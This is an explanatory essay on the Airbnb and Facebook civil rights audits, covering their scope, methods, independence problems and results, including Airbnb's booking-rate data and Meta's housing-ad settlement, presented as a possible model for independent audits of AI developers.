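# Corporate civil rights audits as a model for independent audits of AI developers

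## What a civil rights audit is and how the first two began

A civil rights audit is an outside review of how a company's policies, products and practices affect people protected by anti-discrimination law. In the technology industry, the practice rests mostly on two American cases. In 2016, the home-rental platform Airbnb asked Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate, to lead a review of discrimination on its site. From 2018 to 2020, Murphy led a longer audit of Facebook with Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. No statute required either company to agree. Outsiders could not readily inspect how either company's products worked. The same is true of AI products today, so the two audits are a possible model for independent reviews of AI developers.

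Murphy, quoted by Fair360, defined a civil rights audit as an analysis, by firms with civil rights expertise, of whether an organization's policies, practices and products have "a discriminatory effect" on people who have historically suffered inequity. The related legal term is "protected class", which means a group that shares a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2020) list race, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, national origin, religion and age among these traits, and say that civil rights law applies in education, employment, housing, credit, voting, public accommodations and other areas. An audit limited to race is usually called a racial equity audit.

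Discrimination takes two main forms in American law, and an auditor has to look for both. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a landlord turns an applicant away for being Black. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Suppose a landlord accepts only tenants who earn three times the rent. If 100 white people and 100 Black people apply, and 60 of the white applicants and 45 of the Black applicants meet the rule, the gap is 15 percentage points and Black applicants pass at three quarters of the white rate, although the landlord never asked about race. Whether the rule is unlawful depends roughly on whether the landlord needs it to be sure of being paid, and whether a less harmful check would work as well.

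The word "audit" can mislead readers who know it from accounting. US securities law requires a listed company to hire an independent accounting firm to examine its annual accounts. Licensed accountants do the work under published standards, and a regulator inspects the firms. Civil rights audits have no comparable legal requirement, licensing or regulator. Ronald Machen, a lawyer at the firm WilmerHale who advises companies on such reviews, said in KPMG's *What to know about civil rights audits* that "audit" is "not a defined term in this context". The standards that now exist, such as those in JD Supra's *New Framework for Ensuring Accountability and Comparability in DEIA Efforts*, came after both technology audits had ended. The company decides whether to have an audit, whom to hire and what the audit covers. Machen counted that freedom as a reason to volunteer for one early. He also pointed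 out that a law firm can work under legal privilege. This shields the results from opponents in a lawsuit, which benefits the company more than the people whose treatment is at issue.

Social scientists use the similar term "audit study" for a field experiment in which researchers send landlords, employers or sellers applicants who are alike in all but one trait, then compare the responses. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) reports that US government agencies have run such tests for racial discrimination since 1955. The researchers don't need consent from the people they test, and a careful experiment can isolate the effect of a single trait. It cannot reveal how a company's staff handle complaints, why its engineers built the product as they did, or what its internal data contain. A civil rights auditor can ask about all of these, but needs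 the company's cooperation. At Airbnb, an audit study helped bring about the civil rights audit.

### Airbnb, 2016

Airbnb hosts saw a prospective guest's name, and often a photograph, before accepting or refusing a booking. To test how the name affected hosts' decisions, Edelman and two Harvard colleagues opened twenty guest accounts without photographs, identical except for the name. Ten names were distinctively African-American and ten distinctively white, with five men's and five women's names in each set. The researchers took the names from 1970s Massachusetts birth records and ran a survey to check that people still associated them with race.

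In July 2015 the researchers wrote to about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C. They picked one listing per host and used one of the twenty accounts, assigned at random, to ask whether it was free on a weekend about eight weeks away. Then they tracked the replies for 30 days.

Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white-sounding names and about 42% of those with African-American-sounding names, which made the second group about 16% less likely to be accepted. The gap barely changed when the researchers controlled for the host's race, sex and experience, the price of the listing, or whether host and guest would share the property. Both Black and white hosts discriminated. The gap disappeared among hosts whose review pages showed a recent African-American guest, which suggests that only some hosts were responsible for it. The researchers estimated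 that hosts lost $65 to $100 in rent each time they refused a Black guest.

Each host saw a randomly chosen name, so the names must account for the gap. But Edelman and colleagues caution that a name can suggest social class as well as race, and that "race and socioeconomic status gap" might be a more exact description. The experiment also covered only inquiries in five cities, not completed bookings across the platform. The researchers had wanted about 10,000 responses, enough to study small groups such as African-American hosts, but Airbnb shut down their accounts first, which shows that a platform can cut short even an outside test that doesn't need its permission.

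A host who refuses a guest over a Black-sounding name is practicing disparate treatment. Edelman and colleagues also put part of the blame on Airbnb, because it had chosen to show hosts a guest's name and picture before they decided. On Expedia, by contrast, sellers in effect commit in advance to accept any buyer. Individual hosts were hard to hold legally accountable because, the researchers reported, most legal scholars thought housing discrimination statutes probably did not cover many of the small landlords on the site. Suing Airbnb was nearly impossible too, according to *Belong Anywhere?*, a post on a University of North Carolina law journals site, because the company's terms of service included an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. So the most direct remedy available was for Airbnb to change its own rules.

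The Harvard findings became public in December 2015. Meanwhile, Black travelers were describing being refused by hosts under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. Quirtina Crittenden, who started the hashtag, had found that hosts who turned her down would accept her once she shortened her name to Tina and replaced her portrait with a picture of a city skyline. Her test involved one person and changed two things at once, so it is much weaker evidence than the Harvard experiment. But it was easy to understand and repeat, and many others had similar stories.

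Airbnb approached Murphy in late May 2016 and announced the review on June 2. Murphy had directed the legislative office of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and, in the early 1990s, was the District of Columbia's first director of tourism. In *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* (Murphy 2016), she recalls that she was skeptical at first, having seen many companies "merely pay lip service" to the problem. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, changed her mind. He conceded that the company had been slow to act and that he and his co-founders had not been fully conscious of racial bias when they designed the platform.

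This account of Airbnb's motives comes from a report Murphy wrote for Airbnb, and it gives considerable weight to Chesky's sincerity. It also describes more ordinary pressures: regulators were urging the company to act before government did, elected officials were passing on constituents' complaints, and potential partners in the travel business would work with Airbnb only if it dealt seriously with discrimination.

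Airbnb's own research agreed with the experiment. Murphy reports that it "generally confirmed" that minorities had more trouble booking than other guests. She gives no figure, and Airbnb published measured booking gaps only years later. She adds that the company found it hard to tell whether hosts were rejecting newcomers because of their race or their lack of reviews. The Harvard experiment had already avoided this problem because its twenty guests differed only in name.

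### Facebook, 2018

Facebook's case began with its ad-targeting tools, which let advertisers choose groups of people to include or exclude from an ad's audience. In October 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The reporters showed the targeting options to John Relman, a civil rights lawyer who had just advised on the Airbnb review. He called them "massively illegal" under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which forbids housing ads that state a racial preference.

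Facebook answered that its policies prohibited discriminatory targeting, and that an "affinity" was not a race. It inferred the affinity from the pages and posts users had liked, rather than asking their race. But an advertiser who wanted to keep Black families away could still use the category as a stand-in for race. ProPublica clarified that its test ad was placed among housing ads but did not itself offer housing. The test showed that the tool existed and that Facebook's approval process let the exclusion through, but how often landlords used the tool remained unknown. Facebook later restricted targeting for housing, job and credit ads in a March 2019 legal settlement.

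The 2016 presidential election added a second grievance. Operatives of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization in St. Petersburg, had posed as Americans on social media and stirred up racial conflict. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that they had targeted "no single group of Americans" more than African-Americans (quoted in Roll Call, 2019). Part of the aim was to deter Black people from voting, the BBC reported in *Russian trolls' chief target was 'black US voters' in 2016*. The committee published its finding in October 2019, more than a year after Facebook agreed to the audit, so it confirmed what civil rights groups already feared. Murphy and Cacace record that those groups kept telling Facebook they did not want 2020 to repeat 2016.

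The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, and other organizations called for a civil rights review of Facebook in 2017. That October Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, met the Congressional Black Caucus to discuss discrimination. In April 2018 Senator Cory Booker raised the idea of a review with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, at a Senate hearing. Zuckerberg "indicated openness" to it, according to Insider NJ's *Booker Urges Facebook to Enact Broader Reforms*. Facebook announced the audit on May 2, 2018.

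Facebook announced two reviews that day, as reported in Axios' *Facebook commits to civil rights audit, political bias review* (2018). Murphy would guide the civil rights audit, and Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, would examine complaints that Facebook was biased against conservatives. The pairing suggests that the company was trying to calm critics on both sides while it depended on Republicans in Congress to resist regulation.

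For the legal work, Facebook hired Relman, Dane & Colfax (later Relman Colfax), a Washington firm known for housing, employment and public accommodations cases. Cacace, one of its partners, led the firm's team. The firm was named for John Relman, who had condemned the ad tool two years earlier. Hiring a known critic's firm gave the audit credibility with civil rights groups, although Facebook, like Airbnb, had chosen its own auditor. Vanita Gupta, then head of the Leadership Conference, said she was encouraged by the choice of team.

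### Shareholder demands after 2020

Audits spread beyond technology after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when many companies made public commitments on race and some shareholders wanted a way to hold them to those commitments. In the 2021 season of annual meetings, the CtW Investment Group and the Service Employees International Union filed proposals for racial equity audits at eight large financial institutions, as Governance Intelligence (2021) reported. KPMG counts 13 proposals across all companies that year. None passed, though average support was in the low 30s, according to figures in Perkins Coie's *"Racial Equity Audit" Shareholder Proposals*. Bank of America, one of the eight, told its shareholders that its existing work and regular reporting made an audit "unnecessary", according to American Banker's *Activist investors vow to keep pressing for racial audits at big banks*.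 Both the number of proposals and average support peaked in 2022, when the law firm Fenwick (2026) counts 40 proposals, with average support of 46.0% among the 23 that came to a vote. KPMG records eight majorities that year. Fenwick then counts 29 proposals in 2023 (22.3% average support), 12 in 2024 (13.5%), nine in 2025 (13.9%) and none in the 2026 season up to May 31. Fenwick attributes the decline partly to lawsuits alleging "reverse discrimination", federal orders against diversity programs, and the number of large companies that had already done an audit. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, add that federal agencies have warned of liability under Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, and that the big asset managers now back only requests with a clear financial bearing on the particular company. Investors gave even less support to rival proposals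 for audits of the risks in diversity programs themselves, which never averaged more than 2.6% in any year.

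## How the audits were carried out

Two sets of written guidance for civil rights audits appeared after the Airbnb and Facebook audits ended. In October 2021 Murphy published *The Rationale for and Key Elements of a Business Civil Rights Audit*, which drew on her work at both companies. She consulted more than 30 civil rights organizations and received funding from the Ford Foundation, according to Laura Murphy & Associates' *Civil Rights Leaders and Lead Auditor for Airbnb and Facebook Embrace Audit* (2021). PolicyLink's *Civil Rights Audit Standards* (2024), published that July, is more detailed and contains nine standards. A committee of 11, including business executives, civil rights experts, investors and worker advocates, developed them over a year, also with Ford support. Companies don't have to follow either document, but both show what people in the field came to expect of an audit.

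### Hiring the auditor and setting the scope

In both cases the company under review was the auditor's client. Murphy's 2021 guidance accepts this arrangement and focuses on who inside the company sponsors the audit. She wanted the main sponsor to be the chief executive or the board, so that senior staff would cooperate.

Airbnb came close to that from the start, since Chesky dealt with Murphy himself. At Facebook, Murphy and Cacace record that top management "was not actively engaged" when the work began. Sandberg took charge only after pressure from advocates. Under the 2024 standards, which go further than Murphy's guidance, the board should oversee the audit and the auditor should interview the board at least once. If outsiders have called for the audit, the company should also try to agree with them on the auditor, the scope and the timetable. Civil rights groups had called for Facebook's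 audit, but Facebook picked the auditors.

The Airbnb review had a fairly narrow subject. Murphy had about 90 days to examine how discrimination arose on a platform for booking places to stay. At Facebook, she began by asking civil rights groups what worried them, and the audit's agenda came from their answers: voting, hate speech and harassment, advertising, workforce diversity, algorithms, privacy, and who at the company was responsible for civil rights. The auditors later added the 2020 census and COVID-19. They covered only the United States and the core Facebook app, not Instagram or WhatsApp.

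Even so, Murphy and Cacace wrote in their 2019 report that content moderation was "simply too vast to comprehensively examine" in six months, and the final report acknowledges that it covers some topics in less depth than others. For *Big Tech Civil Rights Audits Should Be Mandated By Law*, Baik and Sridharan (2022) interviewed Murphy and many of the organizations involved, and found that advocates thought better of the Airbnb audit than of Facebook's, partly because of scope. Lodging is a clearly defined area of civil rights law, while Facebook's problems ranged from election disinformation to biased algorithms.

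The 2024 standards allow a limited audit if the auditor's published report gives a credible reason for the limits. They warn that a company that steers an audit toward "noncontroversial" operations may only draw attention to what it left out. The statement of scope in Facebook's final report gives no reason for omitting Instagram and WhatsApp. The standards also set a normal limit of one year but allow more time for large companies, and Facebook's audit took 26 months.

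### Interviews and access

At Airbnb, Murphy spoke with hosts, guests who had suffered discrimination, employees, civil rights leaders, regulators, elected officials and travel executives. Her expert consultants included former US attorney general Eric Holder, John Relman and three academics who study bias or discrimination. She also set up an internal working group of senior staff from 18 departments, including engineering, data science and procurement.

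Murphy writes that a team representing executives from every department conducted the review, and she credits the working group with producing the report. Airbnb's managers therefore did much of the work of investigating their own company, under an outsider's leadership and with outside advice. This let Murphy work directly with people who could explain the product and change it, but it also gave those people a large part in deciding what went into the report about their work.

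Facebook's auditors were more separate from the company. According to the 2019 report, they interviewed over 90 civil rights organizations in the first six months. By the end they had interviewed more than 100, along with hundreds of advocates and several members of Congress. Facebook gave them three full-time program managers and more than 15 other employees who spent part of their time on the audit. Facebook had over two billion users at the time, and the final report names nine people on the auditors' side: Murphy, two consultants to her firm, Cacace and five of her colleagues.

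Meta (2021) wrote that its staff-level working group ensured that the auditors had access to experts and executives and "could sufficiently investigate relevant civil rights concerns". But that group worked for Facebook, and an auditor who depends on the company's staff to find the right engineer or document is likely to see mainly what those staff know about and are willing to share.

Murphy's 2021 guidance calls for "adequate resources" and total access to information, according to Axios' *"Racial audit" playbook pushed on companies with lacking practices* (2021). Under the 2024 standards, the auditor should be able to interview any employee with relevant knowledge, through a confidential channel that protects ordinary staff from retaliation. The standards are looser about data and documents, where the company and the auditor agree on what is enough for a meaningful review without "undue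 burden or expense". If the auditor doesn't get something important, the published report should describe and explain the gap.

### Judging the evidence

A civil rights audit has no pass mark. The Facebook auditors compared the company's conduct with civil rights law, its own stated policies and the complaints that advocates brought to them. They did not compare Facebook with its competitors, because they could not see how those companies worked.

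The Facebook audit's work on hate speech shows how the auditors handled evidence. Advocates complained that Facebook kept removing posts that condemned racism, mistaking them for racist posts. An investigation during the audit took a sample of posts that Facebook had wrongly removed and later restored, and looked for the cause of each mistake. It found that reviewers often needed more context and led to trials of new review methods. One trial let some reviewers specialize in hate speech. Facebook reported that early results showed better accuracy.

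This method can explain how mistakes happen, but it can't establish how common they are, because the sample left out every wrongly removed post that Facebook had never restored. For data on overall enforcement, the auditors relied on the company. According to Facebook figures cited in their 2019 report, the company's software detected 24% of the hate speech it removed in December 2017 before any user reported it, and 65% by March 2019. These percentages exclude hate speech that Facebook missed altogether. The auditors introduce other facts about the review process with "we have been told", an honest indication that nobody outside the company had checked them.

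The 2024 standards would require more. Auditors are told to "trust but verify" by checking the original data instead of accepting a company's summary. Under the standards, however, auditors do not decide whether the company has broken the law, and they review workforce data for general patterns, without a detailed statistical analysis of pay or disparate impact. An audit could therefore meet the standards without establishing how much discrimination employees face.

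### Advising while auditing

The Facebook auditors raised problems as they came up, rather than waiting until the end of the audit, and pressed the company to act on them, sometimes in regular meetings. During 2020, for example, Facebook staff met every week to work through the auditors' proposals on voter suppression.

Facebook's auditors reviewed some changes that they had helped to shape. In March 2019 Facebook banned explicit praise or support for white nationalism, after months of discussion with outside experts, civil rights groups and the auditors. In their next report, the auditors called the ban "a result of the audit" and a noteworthy step forward. They also helped to write questions that product teams would use to spot civil rights problems, and counted those questions as progress in their final report.

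The auditors criticized some of the work they had contributed to. They called the white nationalism ban too narrow, because a post could promote the ideology as long as it avoided the term. They also objected that teams could skip nearly all the reviews that used the new questions. But an auditor who has spent months negotiating a policy has a stake in its success, and outsiders cannot tell how a reviewer without that stake would have judged it. Meta's later tally of 117 "recommendations and actions" makes it even harder to separate the auditing from the work being audited, since it includes steps the company took while the audit was still under way.

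### What the companies published

Airbnb released Murphy's report on September 8, 2016, 98 days after announcing the review. Most of the report's summary describes changes the company had already agreed to make.

Facebook did not at first commit to publishing anything, but advocates pushed for publication, and three reports appeared, in December 2018, June 2019 and July 2020. The last report calls Facebook's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal" and condemns the company's handling of posts by President Trump. Facebook would probably have left out those passages if it had had full control over the text.

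Murphy's 2021 guidance requires companies to publish the audit and a plan for acting on its findings. Under the 2024 standards, a company should announce the audit and name the lead auditor within 30 days of settling the appointment and timetable. The final report should set out the scope, methods, findings and recommendations, though the company may withhold legally privileged material. The methods section should list the materials the auditor examined and the people interviewed, except those who might face retaliation. Facebook's final report has seven subject chapters but no methods chapter, so readers must infer from the phrasing which statements the auditors checked themselves.

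### A worked example: the Algorithmic Bias chapter

The chapter on algorithms in the 2020 report comes closest to what an audit of an AI developer would involve. Facebook used machine-learning models to predict which ads people would click, which posts belonged in their feeds and which posts might break its rules. Such models learn from past data, so they can be less accurate for groups that are underrepresented in the data and can repeat discrimination recorded in it.

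Facebook's main tool for finding these problems, the Fairness Flow, worked on one common type of algorithm. It checked for gaps or skews in the training data and in the instructions given to the model. It also compared the accuracy of the model's predictions across groups, to see whether errors affected some groups more than others.

One of Facebook's examples came from India's 2019 general election. The company had built a model to find posts about civic or political issues, so that human reviewers could check them for attempts to interfere in the vote. Facebook told the auditors that it had used the Fairness Flow to make sure the model was accurate across India's languages and regions. Suppose the model caught 90 of every 100 such posts in Hindi but only 60 of every 100 in Tamil. With equal numbers of posts in each language, its overall rate would be 75%, but Tamil speakers would get less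 protection because fewer of the posts that needed checking would reach a reviewer. Measuring each language separately would reveal the gap. The chapter gives no error rates for this model or any other.

Facebook's second example was Portal, a video-calling device whose camera automatically kept people in the frame. The camera tracked people of some genders and skin tones less well than others. Staff followed the company's fairness guidelines to build a more representative set of test images, then used it to improve the camera.

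Both examples came from Facebook, and both describe a problem it had dealt with. They don't show how many models had never gone through such a check. The auditors report that the Fairness Flow was optional, that some teams had no access to it, and that Facebook had applied it only a limited number of times. A separate pilot, begun in December 2019, let product teams consult specialists about fairness. It was also voluntary and depended on a team first noticing that it might have a problem.

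Murphy and Cacace recommended making these processes mandatory across the company. They wanted every team that built models to follow guidance on known good practice and take training on bias, and wanted Facebook to test its existing models regularly. Facebook had pointed out that experts still disagreed about how to measure fairness. Checking a model for racial bias, for instance, usually requires knowing or estimating people's race, which raises privacy questions. The auditors agreed that these questions were hard but said Facebook could not wait for a consensus "that may never come" before adopting basic safeguards such as inclusive training data.

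The auditors wrote that they could not say how well any of Facebook's pilots worked, partly because the pilots were so new and partly because Facebook had not shown them everything about how the pilots ran. The chapter describes no test that the auditors ran themselves, and it gives readers no way to tell whether any Facebook algorithm treated people unfairly. The auditors' recommendations were sensible on general grounds, since a voluntary check will miss the teams that don't volunteer. Under the 2024 standards, the auditors would have had to explain what was missing and why. The standards also suggest adding a technologist or data scientist to the team for this kind of work.

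### The research Facebook did not share

The auditors knew that their view of the algorithms was incomplete, but they did not know about some of Facebook's research on hate speech. In 2019, during the audit, Facebook staff found that hate speech on the platform disproportionately targeted minorities, especially people of color. According to Baik and Sridharan, The Washington Post revealed in November 2021 that the company had not shared this research with the auditors and that its leaders had only partly addressed the problem. The Post's article came out three days after Meta published the progress report that described the auditors' access as sufficient.

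The research supported what civil rights groups had been telling the auditors, that Facebook's failure to remove hateful posts hurt minorities most. The auditors' 2019 report names this failure as one of three main concerns about content moderation. With the research, the auditors could have argued from Facebook's own data and asked its leaders what they planned to do.

The auditors might not have learned of the research even under the 2024 standards. The standards require a company to supply what the auditor reasonably asks for, but an auditor can't ask for a specific study without knowing it exists. A broad request for all internal research on race and hate speech might have worked, if the company had answered it fully. The confidential channel for employees might have helped more, because someone who had worked on the study could have told the auditors about it without going through management.

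### Independence

The final report disclosed that Murphy and Cacace had both agreed to continue consulting for Facebook, on terms still under discussion. Relman Colfax was also helping to develop civil rights training for Facebook's staff, one of four commitments the company had made in 2019. The auditors judged that Facebook was making progress on all four, so Relman Colfax's team was assessing work that the firm was helping to deliver. US law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to a listed company while they audit its accounts, because a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on its client.

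Airbnb's audit had similar overlaps between reviewers and the company. Murphy advised the company after her 2016 report, and Baik and Sridharan date the audit from 2016 to 2019. Margaret Richardson, a lawyer who worked on the review as an outside adviser, joined Airbnb's policy staff in August 2016, a month before the report came out. Murphy discloses the move and still lists Richardson among the expert consultants.

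The 2024 standards would make such arrangements harder to defend. No one on the audit team may have a conflict of interest or appear to have one, and the lead auditor must certify this in the report. The standards also warn against softening criticism in the hope of future business. Yet they suggest that a company rehire the auditor to check whether it has carried out the recommendations. An auditor who knows the company can do that job faster, but the prospect of a second contract creates some of the same pressure to soften criticism.

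Defenders of the cooperative approach can reply that it won access and changes that a hostile review might not have. The civil rights groups had favored the audit as a less adversarial way to change Facebook, and it gave them more face-to-face contact with executives than they had ever had. By contrast, Airbnb had cut short the Harvard researchers' experiment. According to AFRO, Sandberg later said of Murphy that "we were fine with her having a full and honest voice". Sandberg had sponsored the audit, so her statement is weaker evidence of the auditors' freedom to speak than the final report, in which they attacked decisions by Zuckerberg while planning to keep working for his company.

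That makes it hard to argue that Facebook bought a favorable verdict. The weakness was in the evidence. Cooperation worked well for questions that staff were willing to discuss, such as how a policy was worded or whether a check was mandatory, but badly for facts that could embarrass the company, as the hate speech research shows. Cooperation also did not produce all the gains. The first achievement on the auditors' list, the new limits on ad targeting, came from the settlement of civil rights lawsuits.

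## What Airbnb and Facebook did with the findings

After its audit, Airbnb changed how booking worked and later published figures on how often guests of different races managed to book. Facebook set up a civil rights team and published a count of the recommendations it had carried out. Only Airbnb's figures measure what happened to users, and both sets of figures come from the companies themselves. The best outside evidence is about Facebook's advertising, because lawsuits made some details public and researchers could test the system by buying ads.

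### Airbnb's changes and Project Lighthouse

Airbnb required every user to accept a commitment not to discriminate, made guests' photographs less prominent and set up a permanent anti-bias team. It also promoted Instant Book, which lets guests reserve a place without waiting for the host's approval. This directly addressed the Harvard researchers' complaint that hosts could screen guests before accepting them. In 2018 Airbnb began hiding guests' photographs until the host had accepted the booking.

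In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse to measure whether guests in the United States had different experiences depending on their race. It developed the project with Color Of Change, a racial justice organization, and took advice from privacy groups. Airbnb uses perceived race, meaning the race others would probably assume a guest to be. Fortune (2022) reported that the company judged this from first names and profile photos. Perceived race suits the purpose because a host who discriminates acts on the same kind of impression. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) says that, to protect privacy, the company analyzes trends in aggregate and does not link perceived race to particular people or accounts.

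The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of attempts in which a guest who clicks "Reserve" gets a confirmed booking. The first figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* added figures for 2023.

| Perceived race of guest | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
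| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

(When Airbnb first announced the 2021 results, it gave 94.4% for Latino guests. Its later update and Fortune's report both have 93.4%.)

The gap between Black and white guests' booking success rates fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, but Black guests' relative disadvantage shrank less. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests', so Black guests' attempts were about 46% more likely to fail. In 2023, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, and Black guests' attempts were still about 37% more likely to fail.

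These gaps are much smaller than the eight-point gap in the Harvard experiment, but the two measures are not comparable. Most Airbnb reservations go through Instant Book, where the host makes no decision about the individual guest. Real guests, unlike the Harvard team's accounts, also differ in their reviews and in the places they try to book. The Lighthouse gaps may therefore be partly due to causes other than discrimination by hosts.

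The narrower gap also doesn't show that hosts became less prejudiced. Airbnb attributes part of the gain to making pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. It also relaxed a setting that had limited some hosts' Instant Book listings to guests recommended by all their past hosts. After finding that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews than white and Asian guests, Airbnb began letting the travel companions of the person who booked receive reviews too.

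Airbnb did isolate the effect of one change, hiding guests' photographs until after hosts accepted a booking. This narrowed the Black-white gap by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of the gap at the time, and made no statistically significant difference for other groups. The effect was modest for one of the company's best-known reforms, but unsurprising, because the accounts in the Harvard study had no photographs and hosts had discriminated based on names alone.

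Airbnb runs Lighthouse and decides what to publish from it. Murphy praised the results in the 2024 update, but she was still a senior adviser to the company, so her praise is not independent. Credit for the project is also shared. Rashad Robinson, then president of Color Of Change, said his organization had "negotiated" it, four years after the audit.

### Facebook's tally

Robinson was less impressed with Facebook. When the final audit report came out in July 2020, his organization was helping to lead an advertising boycott of the company. "What we get is recommendations that they end up not implementing," he said, as quoted in AP's *Facebook civil rights audit*.

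Facebook followed the recommendation to hire a civil rights vice president. It created a civil rights team in October 2020, and Roy Austin, a former Justice Department lawyer, took charge of it in January 2021. Austin reported in *Following Through on Meta's Civil Rights Audit Progress* (2021) that the team had nine full-time employees by November 2021. Civil rights training began in July 2022, and more than 50,000 employees had taken it by March 2023.

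In November 2021 Meta counted 65 of the 117 recommendations and actions as implemented, 42 as in progress or ongoing, eight as under evaluation and two as declined. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*, counted 97 as implemented or ongoing, 11 as in progress, three as under evaluation and six as declined. Meta had changed its categories between the two counts, grouping "ongoing" work with unfinished items in 2021 and with finished ones in 2023. Part of the 32-item increase over those 16 months could therefore come from the new grouping rather than from new work. Austin did not say which four items Meta had newly declined.

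The count also gives equal weight to very unequal items. Hiring the vice president is one item, and continuing to consult Murphy and Relman Colfax is another, which Meta marked as implemented. A third is that Facebook had removed some posts under its voting and census rules. Meta acknowledged that some of the election measures it counted as implemented were for 2020 and no longer active.

Progress was slowest on recommendations that would have bound product teams or required the company to release data. By November 2021, Meta had finished none of the seven items on algorithmic bias and was still deciding on the two most demanding, the mandatory bias checks and training. It had also not decided whether to publish which groups were targeted by hate speech or by voter suppression. A recommendation to study how hate speech affected particular groups was marked as in progress. Facebook had kept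 its 2019 research on that subject from the auditors.

Both items Meta had declined by then concerned voting. The auditors wanted human reviewers to look at users' reports of voter interference and users to be able to appeal when a reviewer found no violation. Voting had been among civil rights groups' chief concerns from the start, so those groups lost more than two refusals out of 117 would suggest. Wade Henderson, interim head of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, commended Meta for examining itself but said "more meaningful and substantial work must be done" in the organization's *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021).

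### The Trump posts

In May 2020, while the audit was under way, Facebook left up three posts by President Trump against the auditors' advice. Two called mail voting in Michigan and Nevada illegal. The third, written during the protests over George Floyd's murder, warned that looting would lead to shooting. Zuckerberg defended the decision on grounds of free expression, arguing that people should be able to see what their leaders say so that they can hold them to account. The company also read the third post as a warning that the government might use force, which its rules allowed people to discuss.

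According to GPB, the auditors replied that the posts "clearly violated" Facebook's policies on hate and violent speech and on voter suppression. They also objected to the company's exemption of politicians from fact-checking, which they said "elevates the speech of people who are already powerful", AP reported. Facebook's argument is strongest for offensive opinions, which voters can judge for themselves. It is weaker for false claims about how to vote, because someone who believes a ballot is illegal may throw it away before anyone corrects the claim.

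The auditors did not change Facebook's decision on the posts, but they did get it to change its rules. Facebook reinterpreted its voting policy to prohibit posts that call official voting methods or ballots illegal or fraudulent. It also reviewed its exception for threats of force by the state and developed a framework for judging officials' posts that make such threats. The framework weighs the risk of violence against the public's interest in knowing what the officials said. Meta also reported that it now included the civil rights vice president when staff referred policy decisions with civil rights implications to senior leaders. A stronger version, which would have required that the vice president have a say in key content decisions, was still in progress in late 2021. None of these changes gave the vice president a veto, so Zuckerberg could have made the same decision again.

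### Advertising: from targeting to delivery

Facebook's advertising raised separate problems with ad targeting and ad delivery. Advertisers choose an audience (targeting), and Facebook's software then chooses who in that audience sees the ad (delivery). The software does this partly by predicting who will click, so an ad can reach mostly men or mostly white people even if the advertiser never asked for that.

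ProPublica reports that, after its 2016 test, Facebook quickly promised a system to catch and review discriminatory ads. The company agreed to stronger limits in March 2019, when it settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Communications Workers of America, the ACLU and others. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code, and to let the plaintiffs test the ad platform to see whether the reforms worked. It also created a public library of housing ads and changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that found users similar to those on an advertiser's customer list, into a new version called Special Ad Audiences.

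In December 2019 researchers from Northeastern University and Upturn, a technology research group, published a test of the replacement and found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement. Removing gender from a model's inputs does little to reduce bias if the remaining inputs include interests and habits that differ between men and women. In related research on ad delivery, researchers ran different ads at the same time with the same targeting, so that any difference in who saw them would come from Facebook's software. The audiences differed by race and gender.

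The federal case covered targeting and delivery. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint in August 2018, three months after Facebook announced the civil rights audit, and brought a formal charge in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022, alleging disparate treatment and disparate impact, and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page. The settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a new system for delivering those ads.

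#### How the new system works

The Variance Reduction System compares the people who see a housing ad with the people eligible to see it. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose women make up 55% of the eligible audience and men 45%, after weighting each person by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. If 67% of the ad's showings go to women and 33% to men, the variance is half the sum of the two differences, or ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 percentage points. This means 12% of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to shrink the difference.

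In their settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets, a deadline and a way to check compliance. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, for example, 91.7% had to have a gender variance of no more than 10 points, and 81% had to meet the same limit for estimated race. The civil rights auditors had also raised concerns about ad delivery, but their recommendation, as Meta lists it, was to consult experts on algorithmic fairness.

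The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required an outside reviewer to verify the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the government could object, and a judge would choose if the two sides disagreed. Nobody who had worked for either side on the case could serve as the reviewer. If Meta refused a request for information, the dispute could go to court. The civil rights auditors had none of these protections.

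The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had issued five reports by the end of 2024, and confirmed in the first two that Meta had met the targets. In its first review, Guidehouse used made-up data to check Meta's race estimates, counts and calculations. This can show that the formulas work, but not whether Meta's real counts are right.

#### What outsiders found

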